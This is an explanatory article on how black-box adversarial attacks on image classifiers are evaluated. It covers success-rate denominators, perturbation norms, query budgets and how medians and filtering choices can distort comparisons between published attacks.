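# How black-box attacks on image classifiers are evaluated: test images, success rates, perturbation norms and query counts

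## What a test of a black-box attack consists of

A black-box attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, without using any knowledge of the classifier's internals. Researchers design such attacks to find out how vulnerable a deployed system might be and how robust a given classifier is, and they compare two attacks by running both on a sample of test images. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) names three things to report: how often the attack succeeds, how many times it queries the classifier, and how much it changes the image. All three depend on choices the experimenter makes before the test begins.

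### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one label from a fixed set. The classifiers in this literature are nearly all neural networks, which compute a score for every class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the scores as probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. If a photograph gets 0.55 for "tabby cat", 0.40 for "tiger cat" and 0.05 for everything else, changing the pixels so that 0.08 moves from the first class to the second changes the label. The images for which the top two classes tie form the decision boundary, and the attacker tries to move the picture across it.

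*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for a picture that a network labels correctly until a hardly perceptible change makes the network mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". In the 2013 paper's test on handwritten digits, changes computed to mislead the network were far more effective than random noise. The network still labelled 51% of the digits correctly under noise so strong that a person could hardly read them, but it labelled none correctly after computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong.

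An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". Targeted attacks are much harder. When Chen and colleagues allowed their attack 1,000 queries to a classifier of ordinary photographs, the median change to the image was about seven times as large for a targeted attack as for an untargeted one.

### What the attacker can observe

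The classifier under attack is called the victim model. A white-box attacker has full access to it and can compute the gradient, the direction in which to move the pixels so that the score of the correct class falls fastest. A black-box attacker has to find a substitute for the gradient, and which kind depends on what information about the victim model is available. The effort an attack takes is measured in queries. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) defines a query as sending one input to the model and noting the response.

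In a score-based attack, the victim returns its class probabilities or scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two common approaches. One estimates the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different pictures. The other, random search, tries a random change and keeps it if the score of the correct class drops. SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, is one of the simplest forms of random search. It picks a random direction, adds a small step along it, and subtracts the step instead if adding did not help. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

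A decision-based attack sees only the classifier's final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that already gets a wrong label (random noise will do) and moves in steps towards the source image, the unaltered picture, rejecting any step that brings back the right label. Each label carries little information, so the attack needs many queries. On one standard network it used about 1.2 million per image before it converged.

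In the third case, the attacker has no access to the victim at all. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a classifier they have full access to, and hopes that it also fools the victim. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that it often does, but that success is uneven. Images computed on the larger of two small digit networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the other direction.

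Papers classify black-box attacks differently. Chen and colleagues count transfer attacks as decision-based, while *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) puts them in a separate category. The second scheme is more useful for measurement because a pure transfer attack has no query count to report. Some attacks combine transfer with queries, taking a first guess from a surrogate model and correcting it by querying the target.

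### The size of a change

Most papers measure the change with one of two norms. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of that list and the l-infinity norm is its largest entry, ignoring signs:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

Which of two attacks looks better can depend on the norm used to measure their changes. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If one attack changes them by +0.03, −0.04 and 0, the change has an l2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an l-infinity norm of 0.04. If a second attack changes all three pixels by 0.03, the change has an l2 norm of √0.0027, about 0.052, and an l-infinity norm of 0.03. The first attack therefore makes the smaller change by l2 but the larger one by l-infinity.

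The size of a perturbation norm depends on the brightness scale and, for l2, on the size of the picture. Many papers scale brightness from 0 to 1, while image files run from 0 to 255, so l-infinity limits often appear as fractions like 8/255. A change of 8/255 in every value gives an l2 norm of about 1.7 on a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and about 12.2 on one of 224 by 224, so an l2 limit means little without the resolution. Brendel and colleagues adjust for picture size by squaring the l2 norm and dividing by the number of values. On that measure, the first change above comes to 0.0008 instead of 0.05.

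### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

A fixed-budget attack must succeed within a norm limit, usually written ε, that the experimenter sets in advance. A well-known example is the Square Attack. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) explains that it adds square patches at random places and keeps a patch if it increases the victim's error. In the l-infinity version, every value the attack alters ends up ε above or ε below the original, so the norm of a successful perturbation is known beforehand and need not be tabulated. Whether the attack succeeds varies from image to image, and the success rate is the share of images on which it does.

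A minimum-norm attack, such as the Boundary Attack or Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. These attacks start with a change that already produces a wrong label and then only shrink it, so they yield an adversarial example for practically every image, and a success rate near 100% would be uninformative on its own. The useful result is the distribution of distances between the original images and their adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues plot the median distance, with the quartiles as error bars, against the number of queries. The query count is necessary because the distance depends on when the experimenter stops the attack. On one network with small colour images, the median l2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000.

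If d(x) is the distance that the attack found for image x, the success rate at limit ε is the share of attacked images with d(x) ≤ ε, so one run gives the success rate for every ε. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) prefer minimum-norm attacks for this reason, and *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) points out that a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each limit. But the distance found is only an upper bound on the smallest distance that would work, so a poor attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

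Testing at a single perturbation limit, ε, can also mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots robust accuracy, the share of all test images still classified correctly after the attack, as a curve over ε. The curves of different models can cross, so their ranking can depend on ε. Changing ε from the value that a standard leaderboard uses moved all 10 of the paper's ImageNet models by at least two places under l-infinity, and 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five under l2. Most of the attacks behind these rankings use gradients, so black-box attacks may not change the rankings as much.

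SimBA doesn't fit neatly into either type, because its cap on the number of steps also limits the perturbation's norm. Its steps have a fixed length, 0.2 in the main experiments, and are at right angles to each other, so the l2 norm after T accepted steps is 0.2 × √T. The norm is therefore 2 after 100 accepted steps and 20 after 10,000.

### The images

Most ImageNet tests use data from the annual recognition contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The data has 1,000 classes, many of them similar (120 are dog breeds), with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. There are another 100,000 test images, but the organisers keep their labels secret, so attack papers use the validation set. Each image has one official label. The organisers rechecked 1,500 of the test images by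 hand and found five wrong labels, too few to matter much here.

CIFAR-10 is a smaller dataset. It holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes such as "frog" and "truck", and its 10,000 test images include 1,000 of each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Papers on transfer attacks usually use the ImageNet-compatible dataset, which contains 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition.

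### Running the test

The experimenter first chooses which classifiers to attack, called the victim models. Zheng and colleagues ran their query attacks against eight victims on ImageNet, three of which had been trained on adversarial examples to make them more resistant. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses eleven victim models and nine surrogate models.

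Almost no test uses all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. At the 25,000 queries per image that Chen and colleagues allowed, testing one attack on one classifier with the full set could take 1.25 billion queries. Chen and colleagues used 100 images from ten classes, Brendel and colleagues used 250, and Guo and colleagues used 1,000.

Then the experimenter sets the goal, the norm and its limit, and the query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image. Budgets vary widely. The 2026 diffusion paper allows 360 or 720 queries per image, a small fraction of what Chen and colleagues allowed. The experimenter then runs the attack and records one line for each image. The lines below are invented, for an untargeted attack with an l2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. This attack does not enforce the norm limit itself, so the experimenter applies it afterwards.

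| Image | True label | Label before | Label after | l2 norm | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tabby cat | tabby cat | lynx | 2.1 | 640 |
| 2 | school bus | school bus | minibus | 4.4 | 3,900 |
| 3 | beagle | beagle | beagle | none found | 10,000 |
| 4 | wall clock | analog clock | analog clock | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | goldfish | goldfish | coral reef | 1.3 | 210 |
| 6 | acoustic guitar | acoustic guitar | electric guitar | 5.8 | 7,200 |

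The victim model misclassified image 4 before the attack began, so the usual filter, which keeps only correctly classified images, excludes it. Of the other five, images 1, 2 and 5 meet both limits, for a success rate of 60%. Without the norm limit, image 6 also counts and the rate rises to 80%. With the norm limit back in place and a budget of 1,000 queries, only images 1 and 5 count and the rate is 40%. Only the limits differ between the three cases, since the attack, the victim and the images are the same.

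Other choices affect the summary but don't appear in the table. The experimenter may have drawn the images at random or taken the same number from each class, and may have used one set for all victim classifiers or a separate set for each. With five images, one lucky draw can raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. The experimenter also has to decide whether the average query count includes image 3, and whether the typical norm is a mean or a median. Mahmood and Rathbun built a framework for telling when success rates from different papers are comparable, and they conclude that the attack conditions have to match.

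The effect of each choice can partly be worked out by arithmetic. For example, the definition of the success rate is enough to show how keeping image 4 changes it. Measuring the size of the effect in practice requires data. Attack papers provide some from their own experiments, often with several norm limits or query counts side by side, though the people running the comparison usually have an attack of their own in it. Resampling studies keep the attack and the victim fixed and redraw the images, which isolates the effect of chance in image selection. Benchmarks run many attacks under one set of rules, so they are good for ranking attacks but of little help in assessing any rule they never vary. Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as a benchmark. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found no standardised benchmark for transfer attacks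 and set out to provide one, although Zheng and colleagues had already tested 30 such attacks under common settings. Finally, in re-tests, researchers run published attacks again under equal conditions to see how much of a reported advantage remains.

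## Why only correctly classified images are attacked

An untargeted attack tries to make the victim model mislabel an image. If the model already mislabels the image before the attack, counting it as a success credits the attack with an error it didn't cause and inflates the success rate. Guo and colleagues therefore tested only on images that the victim model classified correctly.

The correct-only filter limits attacks to images that the classifier already labels correctly. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and describe the filter as an implicit assumption of the evaluations. Some tests don't use it, and those that do apply it in different ways.

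### How much misclassified images inflate the success rate

Suppose an experimenter runs the same attack on two classifiers, A and B, using the same 1,000 images. A classifies 800 of them correctly and B classifies 600 correctly. The attack fools each classifier on half of the images it had classified correctly.

| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 800 | 600 |
| Correct images that the attack fools | 400 | 300 |
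| Wrong after the attack, including those wrong before | 600 | 700 |
| Success rate over correct images | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate over all images | 60% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 30% |

The attack did equally well against A and B. B looks easier to fool when all images are counted, but the ten-point gap comes entirely from its extra mistakes on unaltered images.

The inflation has a simple formula. Write a for the victim's clean accuracy and s for the success rate over correct images. If the misclassified images all stay wrong and count as successes, the unfiltered rate u is

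$$u=(1-a)+a\,s,\qquad u-s=(1-a)(1-s)$$

The inflation is therefore largest when the victim is inaccurate and the attack is weak. Against victim B, a true success rate of 5% appears as 43%, while a true rate of 95% appears as 97%. Unfiltered rates also make attacks look more alike than they are. For example, true rates of 5% and 50%, a tenfold difference, appear as 43% and 70%.

### Norms of zero

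The same images distort the perturbation norm. A misclassified image needs no change, so it goes into the list of norms as a zero.

Suppose the experimenter now uses a minimum-norm attack, which finds a distance for every image. Victim B's sorted list of 1,000 norms begins with 400 zeros, one for each image B already misclassifies. The median, at about the 500th place, is therefore the norm of the 100th of the 600 correctly classified images, which is their one-sixth quantile. Victim A's list begins with 200 zeros, so its median is the norm of the 300th of 800 correctly classified images, or their three-eighths quantile. In general, for a victim with clean accuracy a, the median over all images is the 1 − 1/(2a) quantile of the correctly classified ones. If clean accuracy is below 50%, the median is zero no matter how poor the attack is.

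If the norms on correctly classified images are spread evenly from 0 to 6 for both victims, the median is 3 for each. Including the zeros for misclassified images lowers it to 2.25 for A and 1 for B, so two equally robust classifiers seem to differ by more than a factor of two. The mean changes less, because including the zeros only multiplies it by the clean accuracy, which lowers it from 3 to 2.4 for A and 1.8 for B.

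### A wrong label and a changed label

These zeros appear only if success means a label that differs from the true one. Chen and colleagues define untargeted success as a change in the classifier's original decision, even if that decision was wrong. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) use the same definition in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, for an attack meant to work with fewer than 200 queries. Under this definition, an attack on a misclassified image does not succeed automatically, because it still has to change the classifier's label.

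If an image is already misclassified, an attack may change its label to the correct one and still count as a success. This happens, for example, when the victim model labels a wall clock "analog clock" and the attack changes the label to "wall clock".

Without the filter, the two definitions can give different rates for the same run. Suppose the attack on victim B also changes the label of 280 of the 400 misclassified images, 40 of them to the correct label. Counting changed labels gives 300 + 280 = 580 successes, or 58%, while counting wrong labels gives 300 + 360 = 660, or 66%. With the filter, both rates are 50%, because the original decision on a correctly classified image is the true label. Chen and colleagues and Shukla and colleagues attack only correctly classified images, so the choice of definition doesn't affect their results. Suya and colleagues note that the definitions coincide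 in their setting.

A third possibility is to compare the victim's answer with the true label of the altered picture. Most papers assume that a small change leaves the true label alone, which is reasonable under a tight norm limit but less safe for attacks that redraw the picture. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* sets no norm limit on the final image and warns that steering the image towards a competing class can change its meaning in unwanted ways. If the altered picture really does show the competing class, the victim's new label is correct, and the filter can't catch this because it is applied only to the picture before the attack.

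### From success rate to robust accuracy

With the filter in place, a reader can convert a success rate into the accuracy that remains after the attack. Chen and colleagues give the relation, in which both the perturbed accuracy and the success rate refer to the same distance limit:

$$\text{perturbed accuracy}=\text{original accuracy}\times(1-\text{success rate})$$

Victim B's robust accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, as in the table. In one of Chen and colleagues' own tests, HopSkipJump fooled the network on about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images with only 1,000 queries per image, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. If the network classifies 92% of all test images correctly, its robust accuracy at that limit is 0.92 × 0.3, or about 28%.

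The relation is exact if the attack leaves misclassified images alone. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines its measures this way, applying the attack only to correctly classified samples and then measuring accuracy over all samples. If the experimenter attacks every image instead, some misclassified images may become correctly classified. If r is the share of misclassified images that do, the accuracy after the attack is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r, and a success rate calculated from the two accuracies is too low by r(1 − a)/a. With r at 10%, the estimate for victim B would be about 43% instead of 50%.

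*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had to estimate success rates for attacked images whose clean originals were unavailable. To check the method, the paper compared estimated and actual success rates for all 684 pairings of 36 models and 19 attacks. The estimates were too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93, which the paper attributes to misclassified images that became correct under attack. An error of three points is tolerable for a rough conversion, but it is larger than many of the gaps between competing attacks.

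With targeted attacks, robust accuracy is instead lower than the formula predicts. An attack that aims for "ostrich" but produces "goose" counts as a failure, even though the classifier's label is wrong.

The two accuracies must also describe the same population. Chen and colleagues measured success only on correctly classified images, where the victim's accuracy before the attack is 100%, so the original accuracy in the formula has to come from a wider test set. The conversion is then an estimate that works only if the attacked images are typical of all the images the victim classifies correctly. Taking equal numbers from each class, as Chen and colleagues did, can make them less typical because it changes the weight of each class.

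The accuracy figures in *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) are easy to misread because they cover only images that were correctly classified before the attack. The test set is 1,000 such ImageNet images, one per class. On these images, the Square Attack lowers the accuracy of an undefended MaxViT-T network from 100% to 15.1%, which means the attack's success rate is 84.9%. If the network classifies 80% of all ImageNet images correctly, its robust accuracy over all of them would be closer to 12%.

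One defence in the comparison adds random noise to every input before classification, so the same picture can get a correct label on one query and a wrong one on the next. On the 1,000 pictures that the undefended networks had classified correctly, this defence lowered accuracy to between 95.7% and 98.6% without any attack. The other defences change only the scores and not the label, so their accuracy starts at 100%. With the noise defence, a single query can't settle whether an image belongs in the test, because the image is labelled correctly only with some probability. The experimenter can query each image several times beforehand, or measure how often the label is wrong without an attack and report that rate next to the success rate.

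### The case for reporting robust accuracy

Someone who relies on a classifier wants to know how often it will be right under attack. The success rate doesn't measure this, because it leaves out the images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The attack has the same success rate against victims A and B, but A still classifies 400 of 1,000 images correctly afterwards and B only 300.

The filtered rate can also make a defence look effective when it is not. Suppose the owner of victim A retrains it, and it now misclassifies, with no attack, 200 of the 400 images on which the attack used to fool it. Nothing else changes. Clean accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The attack now fools 200 of 600 correctly classified images, so its success rate falls from 50% to 33%. Robust accuracy stays at 40%, because retraining has not protected any image. This example is extreme, but Fu and colleagues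 note that training a network on adversarial examples does reduce its clean accuracy. Images near the decision boundary are plausibly both the easiest to attack and the first that a retrained network gets wrong.

Robust accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it mixes ordinary mistakes with vulnerability to the attack. If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and an attack fools it on two thirds of the images it classified correctly, its robust accuracy is 30%, the same as victim B's. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* therefore also reports a success rate on correctly classified images only, to separate the effect of the attack from errors the model makes anyway.

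The choice of measure hardly matters when two attacks are run against the same victim model on the same images. Clean accuracy is then constant, so both measures rank the attacks in the same order if misclassified images stay misclassified. The choice matters when the victim models differ, so it matters most to people who compare defences. The simplest remedy is to report clean accuracy alongside either measure, so that readers can calculate the other.

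### The denominators in use

The success rate is usually computed only over the images that the attacked model classifies correctly. Shukla and colleagues did this for three ImageNet classifiers, excluding the images that each one already misclassified. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) starts from all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a fixed order and applies the same rule. The paper notes that models given the same list of images can still be tested on different subsets of it. For any one model, though, every attack is tested on the same images at every limit. The paper also states that its N counts the images left after filtering, which readers need to know to recover clean accuracy.

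In a transfer attack, the surrogate also misclassifies some of the original images. If the attack stops as soon as the surrogate is wrong, it returns those images unchanged. Any that the victim classifies correctly then count as failures, even though the attack never perturbed them. Suppose the victim classifies 800 images correctly and the surrogate misclassifies 80 of them. If the attack succeeds on half of the other 720, the success rate is 360/800, or 45%. Testing only images that both models classify correctly would give 360/720, or 50%. The surrogate's mistakes can therefore lower the success rate, while the victim's raise it. Attacks that run for a fixed number of steps avoid the problem with the surrogate's mistakes, because they alter the image even if the surrogate already misclassifies it.

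The strictest filter keeps only images that every surrogate and victim model classifies correctly before the attack, so that errors they already make don't affect the result.

Counting images that the target misclassifies before the attack as successes can also distort a ratio of two success rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target, to account for targets that resist both. If transfer succeeds on 30% of correctly classified images and the white-box attack on 60%, the normalised rate is 0.5. If the target also misclassifies 20% of all images without an attack and the experimenter counts those as successes, the two success rates become 44% and 68%, and the normalised rate rises to 0.65.

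Some papers do not exclude images that were misclassified before the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* defines an adversarial example as one that changes a correct label to a wrong one, but its success rate is the share of all adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies, whether or not the victim classified the original images correctly.

This probably matters little for most of the benchmark's victim models. One of the weakest attacks succeeds only 7.5% of the time against a vision transformer, so that model can't have misclassified many of the 1,000 images before the attack. It matters more for an adversarially trained model, against which even the weakest untargeted attacks score 38% to 40%. That suggests the model misclassifies about 38% of the images without any attack. The attacks that the benchmark calls gradient-based score from 39.7%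 to 49.7% against it. If its clean error is 38%, their success rates over correctly classified images range from about 3% to about 19%. The best of these attacks would then be about seven times as effective as the worst, whereas the published figures suggest only a modest advantage.

The 2026 diffusion paper doesn't filter its 1,000 images either, but it reports robust accuracy, which should be computed over all images, and doesn't present the remainder as a success rate. It also gives the victims' clean accuracy, which averages 89.4% over its eleven main victims and ranges from 78.7% to 90.3% over four adversarially trained ones, so a reader can convert robust accuracy to a success rate. The table below shows this conversion for the four adversarially trained victims under DiffAttack, an earlier transfer attack that the paper uses as a baseline. The first two columns of numbers come from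 the paper, and the other two are calculated from them with the formulas above.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Wrong after attack, all images | Success rate, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (adv) | 84.4% | 42.6% | 57.4% | 49.5% |
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | 79.4% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 48.5% |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | 78.7% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) | 90.3% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 43.3% |

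The first victim network seems harder to fool than the second and third when the success rate is computed over all images, but it is the easiest of the four to fool when only correctly classified images count. This doesn't prove that the first network is more vulnerable, because the gaps are only one or two percentage points and the conversion between the two rates assumes that misclassified images stay misclassified. It does show that the choice of denominator alone can reverse the order of real classifiers. The fourth network is the hardest to fool by either measure.

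A measure's name doesn't show which denominator a paper used. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against models that recognise targets in radar images, defines the "fooling rate" over correctly classified images only and uses it as another name for the attack success rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies, without mentioning whether the model classified them correctly before the attack. For victim B, the first definition gives 50% and the second gives 70%.

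### Images that every victim classifies correctly

A test with several victim models can use a separate image set for each model, containing the images it classifies correctly, or a common set of images that all the models classify correctly. With a common set, every model is attacked on the same images, so differences between models cannot come from the choice of images.

Testing only on images that every victim model classifies correctly favours easily recognised images. Unusual angles, cluttered scenes and pairs of similar breeds tend to drop out. Images that many networks recognise are plausibly further from the decision boundary, which would make them harder to attack than the average correctly classified image.

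Testing only on images that all victims classify correctly doesn't affect every victim equally. Suppose A correctly classifies all 600 images that B does, plus 200 more. The common set is then B's 600 images, so the attack's success rate against B stays at 50%. If 150 of the 400 images on which the attack fools A are among the 200 that B misclassifies, the attack fools A on 250 of the 600 common images, or 42%. A now looks more robust than B, although the attack's success rate was 50% against both on their own image sets.

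Both comparisons are legitimate. A holds up better than B on the 600 shared images, but the per-model sets hide this because A's set also includes 200 hard images that B misclassifies even without an attack. The common set leaves out those 200 images, which A classifies correctly before the attack but usually misclassifies afterwards.

The common set also depends on which other victims are tested. If a victim C is added that misclassifies 100 of the 600 shared images, the set shrinks to 500. Suppose the attack had fooled A on 70 of the removed images and B on 80. Its success rate then falls from 42% to 36% (180 of 500) against A and from 50% to 44% (220 of 500) against B, although neither victim nor the attack has changed. Success rates from two papers that use common sets with different victims therefore aren't directly comparable, even for a victim that appears in both.

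The more the victims' mistakes overlap, the less the common set shrinks. If victims A and B correctly classify 80% and 60% of 1,000 images, the common set holds at most 600 images, when B's mistakes include all of A's, and at least 400, when the two never fail on the same image. Adding a third victim with 70% accuracy leaves the maximum at 600 but lowers the minimum to 100. Networks trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same images, which keeps real common sets well above the minimum. The one that Ozbulak and colleagues used for a study of source images still had 19,025 images. If an experimenter records every victim's prediction on every unaltered image and attacks each victim on all the images it classifies correctly, the same run provides results for both the common set and each victim's own set.

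## Success rates and median perturbation norms

Attack papers usually summarize a test with a success rate, a median perturbation norm, or both. Each depends on limits that the experimenter chooses. These limits vary between papers, so one attack can have several success rates and medians against the same network.

### The conditions behind a success rate

Mahmood and Rathbun describe what a paper counts as a success with three digits, written [w_c, w_q, w_ε]. The first is 1 if the classifier must give a wrong label, the second is 1 if the attack must finish within a query budget, and the third is 1 if the change must stay within a norm limit. A 0 means that the paper doesn't impose that condition. With all three in force, the success rate is

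$$\frac{\#\{x\in X:\ \text{label wrong},\ q(x)\le Q,\ \|\delta(x)\|\le\varepsilon\}}{\#X}$$

where X is the set of images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, q(x) is the number of queries spent on image x, δ(x) is the change found, and Q and ε are the two limits.

Their example compares two score-based attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. The reported success rates are 92.2% for the Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, although their own table of results gives ZO-ADMM 98%. These rates are not comparable, because the Square Attack (code [1, 0, 1]) has an l2 limit of 5, while ZO-ADMM (code [1, 0, 0]) succeeds with any wrong label, however large the change. By ZO-ADMM's rule, the Boundary Attack would score 100% before its first step, because it starts from random noise that the network already mislabels. A fair comparison needs the share of images for which ZO-ADMM's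 change has an l2 norm of 5 or less, which can't be calculated from the 100%.

Success rates for attacks with the same code still aren't directly comparable if their perturbation limits differ. P-RGF, another attack with the code [1, 0, 1], succeeded on 98.1% of images against Inception-v3, but its l2 limit was about 16.4, more than three times the Square Attack's. The Square Attack's success rate rises from 92.2% to 99.7%, and its average query count drops from 1,100 to 197, when the limit is an l-infinity norm of 0.05. That limit is much looser because it allows an l2 norm of up to about 19 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

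The second digit is the least informative of the three. Mahmood and Rathbun give the Square Attack a 0 for this digit, but they also say that it runs until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of iterations. Since the attack fails on 7.8% of images, it must have reached a limit on those images. The 0 can therefore only mean that the definition of success doesn't include the query limit, and readers still need to know what that limit was.

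### Medians, means and failed attacks

A minimum-norm attack returns one perturbation per image, and the experimenter has to reduce their norms to a single figure. Norms can't fall below zero, but an attack that gets stuck on an image can return a perturbation many times larger than usual. Suppose the l2 norms for five images are 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 21. The mean is 5.0, which is larger than four of the five norms, and the median is 1.1. The median better represents a typical image, and it would still be 1.1 if the largest norm were 210.

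When perturbation norms have a long upper tail, their mean is larger than their median, so comparing one attack's mean with another's median favors the second attack. Chen and colleagues do this when they compare HopSkipJump with white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. They give an average l2 distance for the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard white-box method, but tabulate median distances for HopSkipJump. The Carlini-Wagner average is 0.33, and they judge that targeted HopSkipJump gets comparably close with 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

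Mahmood and Rathbun object that a median norm reported alone doesn't show how many images ended up misclassified. This hardly matters for HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, since both start from a misclassified image and keep it misclassified. But it matters a lot when an attack can fail to find a misclassified image, because the median then depends on how the experimenter handles failures.

An experimenter can give each failure an infinite norm, because the attack found no change of any size that worked. Suppose attack A finds changes for all 100 test images, with norms of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. Attack B finds the same changes as A on the 60 images where A's norms are smallest, and fails on the other 40. With infinite norms for the failures, both attacks have a median of 5.05. If the experimenter drops the failures instead, B's median falls to 3.05, and B looks much stronger than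 A although it never found a smaller change.

Despite the infinite values, the median stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images, whereas a single failure makes the mean infinite. If the attack fails on half or more, the median is no longer finite, and the experimenter can instead report a success rate or a lower quantile, such as the norm within which the attack succeeds on a quarter of the images.

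### Two readings of one curve

The perturbation norms that a minimum-norm attack reaches after a given number of queries determine its success rate at every limit ε. A plot of success rate against ε also shows the median norm, which is the ε at which the curve reaches 50%. If the attack fails on so many images that the curve never reaches 50%, there is no median norm.

Chen and colleagues report both a median perturbation norm and a success rate for HopSkipJump, and the two results are consistent. The median l-infinity norm after 1,000 queries to their ImageNet network is 0.057, or 14.5 on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. They also write that the attack kept the largest change to any pixel value within 16 on that scale for half of the images.

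An attack's success rate passes 50% at a given norm limit when its median perturbation norm falls below that limit, so a table of medians also gives some success rates. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) tested several untargeted decision-based attacks on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, and plotted success rates at an l2 limit of 2.5. Their own attack, CGBA, had a median of 2.55 after 2,500 queries, so it passed 50% just after that. SurFree, an earlier attack that searches without estimating a gradient, passed 50% between 5,000 and 7,500 queries. HopSkipJump passed it only at about 10,000, when its median was 2.49.

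A median gives only one point on the curve. In the invented example below, two attacks have the same median on five images, but their other results are mostly different.

| | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| l2 norms found | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 2.0, 6.0, 9.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Success rate at limit 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| Success rate at limit 2.5 | 100% | 60% |

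Q is the better attack if the changes must be too small to notice, and P is better if a norm of 2.5 is acceptable. Quartiles would have shown this difference, so they are worth reporting alongside the median.

### Converting between scales

The size-adjusted measure in the Boundary Attack paper needs converting before anyone can compare it with l2 norms. Brendel and colleagues score an attack by the median of that measure over the test images:

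$$S=\operatorname{median}_i\left(\frac{1}{N}\|\delta_i\|_2^2\right),\qquad \text{median l2 norm}=\sqrt{N\,S}$$

N is the number of values in the image, which is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 at ResNet-50's usual input size. The conversion works for medians because squaring the norms keeps the images in the same order, so the same image remains in the middle. With an even number of images, the median is the average of the two middle values, and the conversion is very slightly off. The conversion doesn't work for means. For example, norms of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2, but the mean of their squares is 5, whose square root is 2.24.

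Converting the Boundary Attack's scores to l2 norms requires knowing the scale of the pixel values. The paper's text gives a range of 0 to 255, but its pseudocode draws the starting noise from between 0 and 1. The published scores only make sense on the 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-10, where N is 3,072, the Boundary Attack's score of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ converts to an l2 norm of 0.13, in line with the medians of 0.12 and 0.13 that HopSkipJump later reached on other CIFAR-10 networks. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack's CIFAR-10 score of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ converts to 0.30, close to the average of 0.33 that Chen and colleagues quote. If the scores were on the 0-to-255 scale, the equivalent norms on the 0-to-1 scale would be 255 times smaller than these, far below any others in the literature.

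The table applies the conversion to the ResNet-50 scores. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per value, measured in grey levels, the whole-number steps from 0 to 255 that an image file can store.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Access | Score S | Median l2 norm | Change per value, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | gradients | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Carlini-Wagner | gradients | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18 | 0.12 |
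| Boundary Attack | labels only | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | 0.08 |
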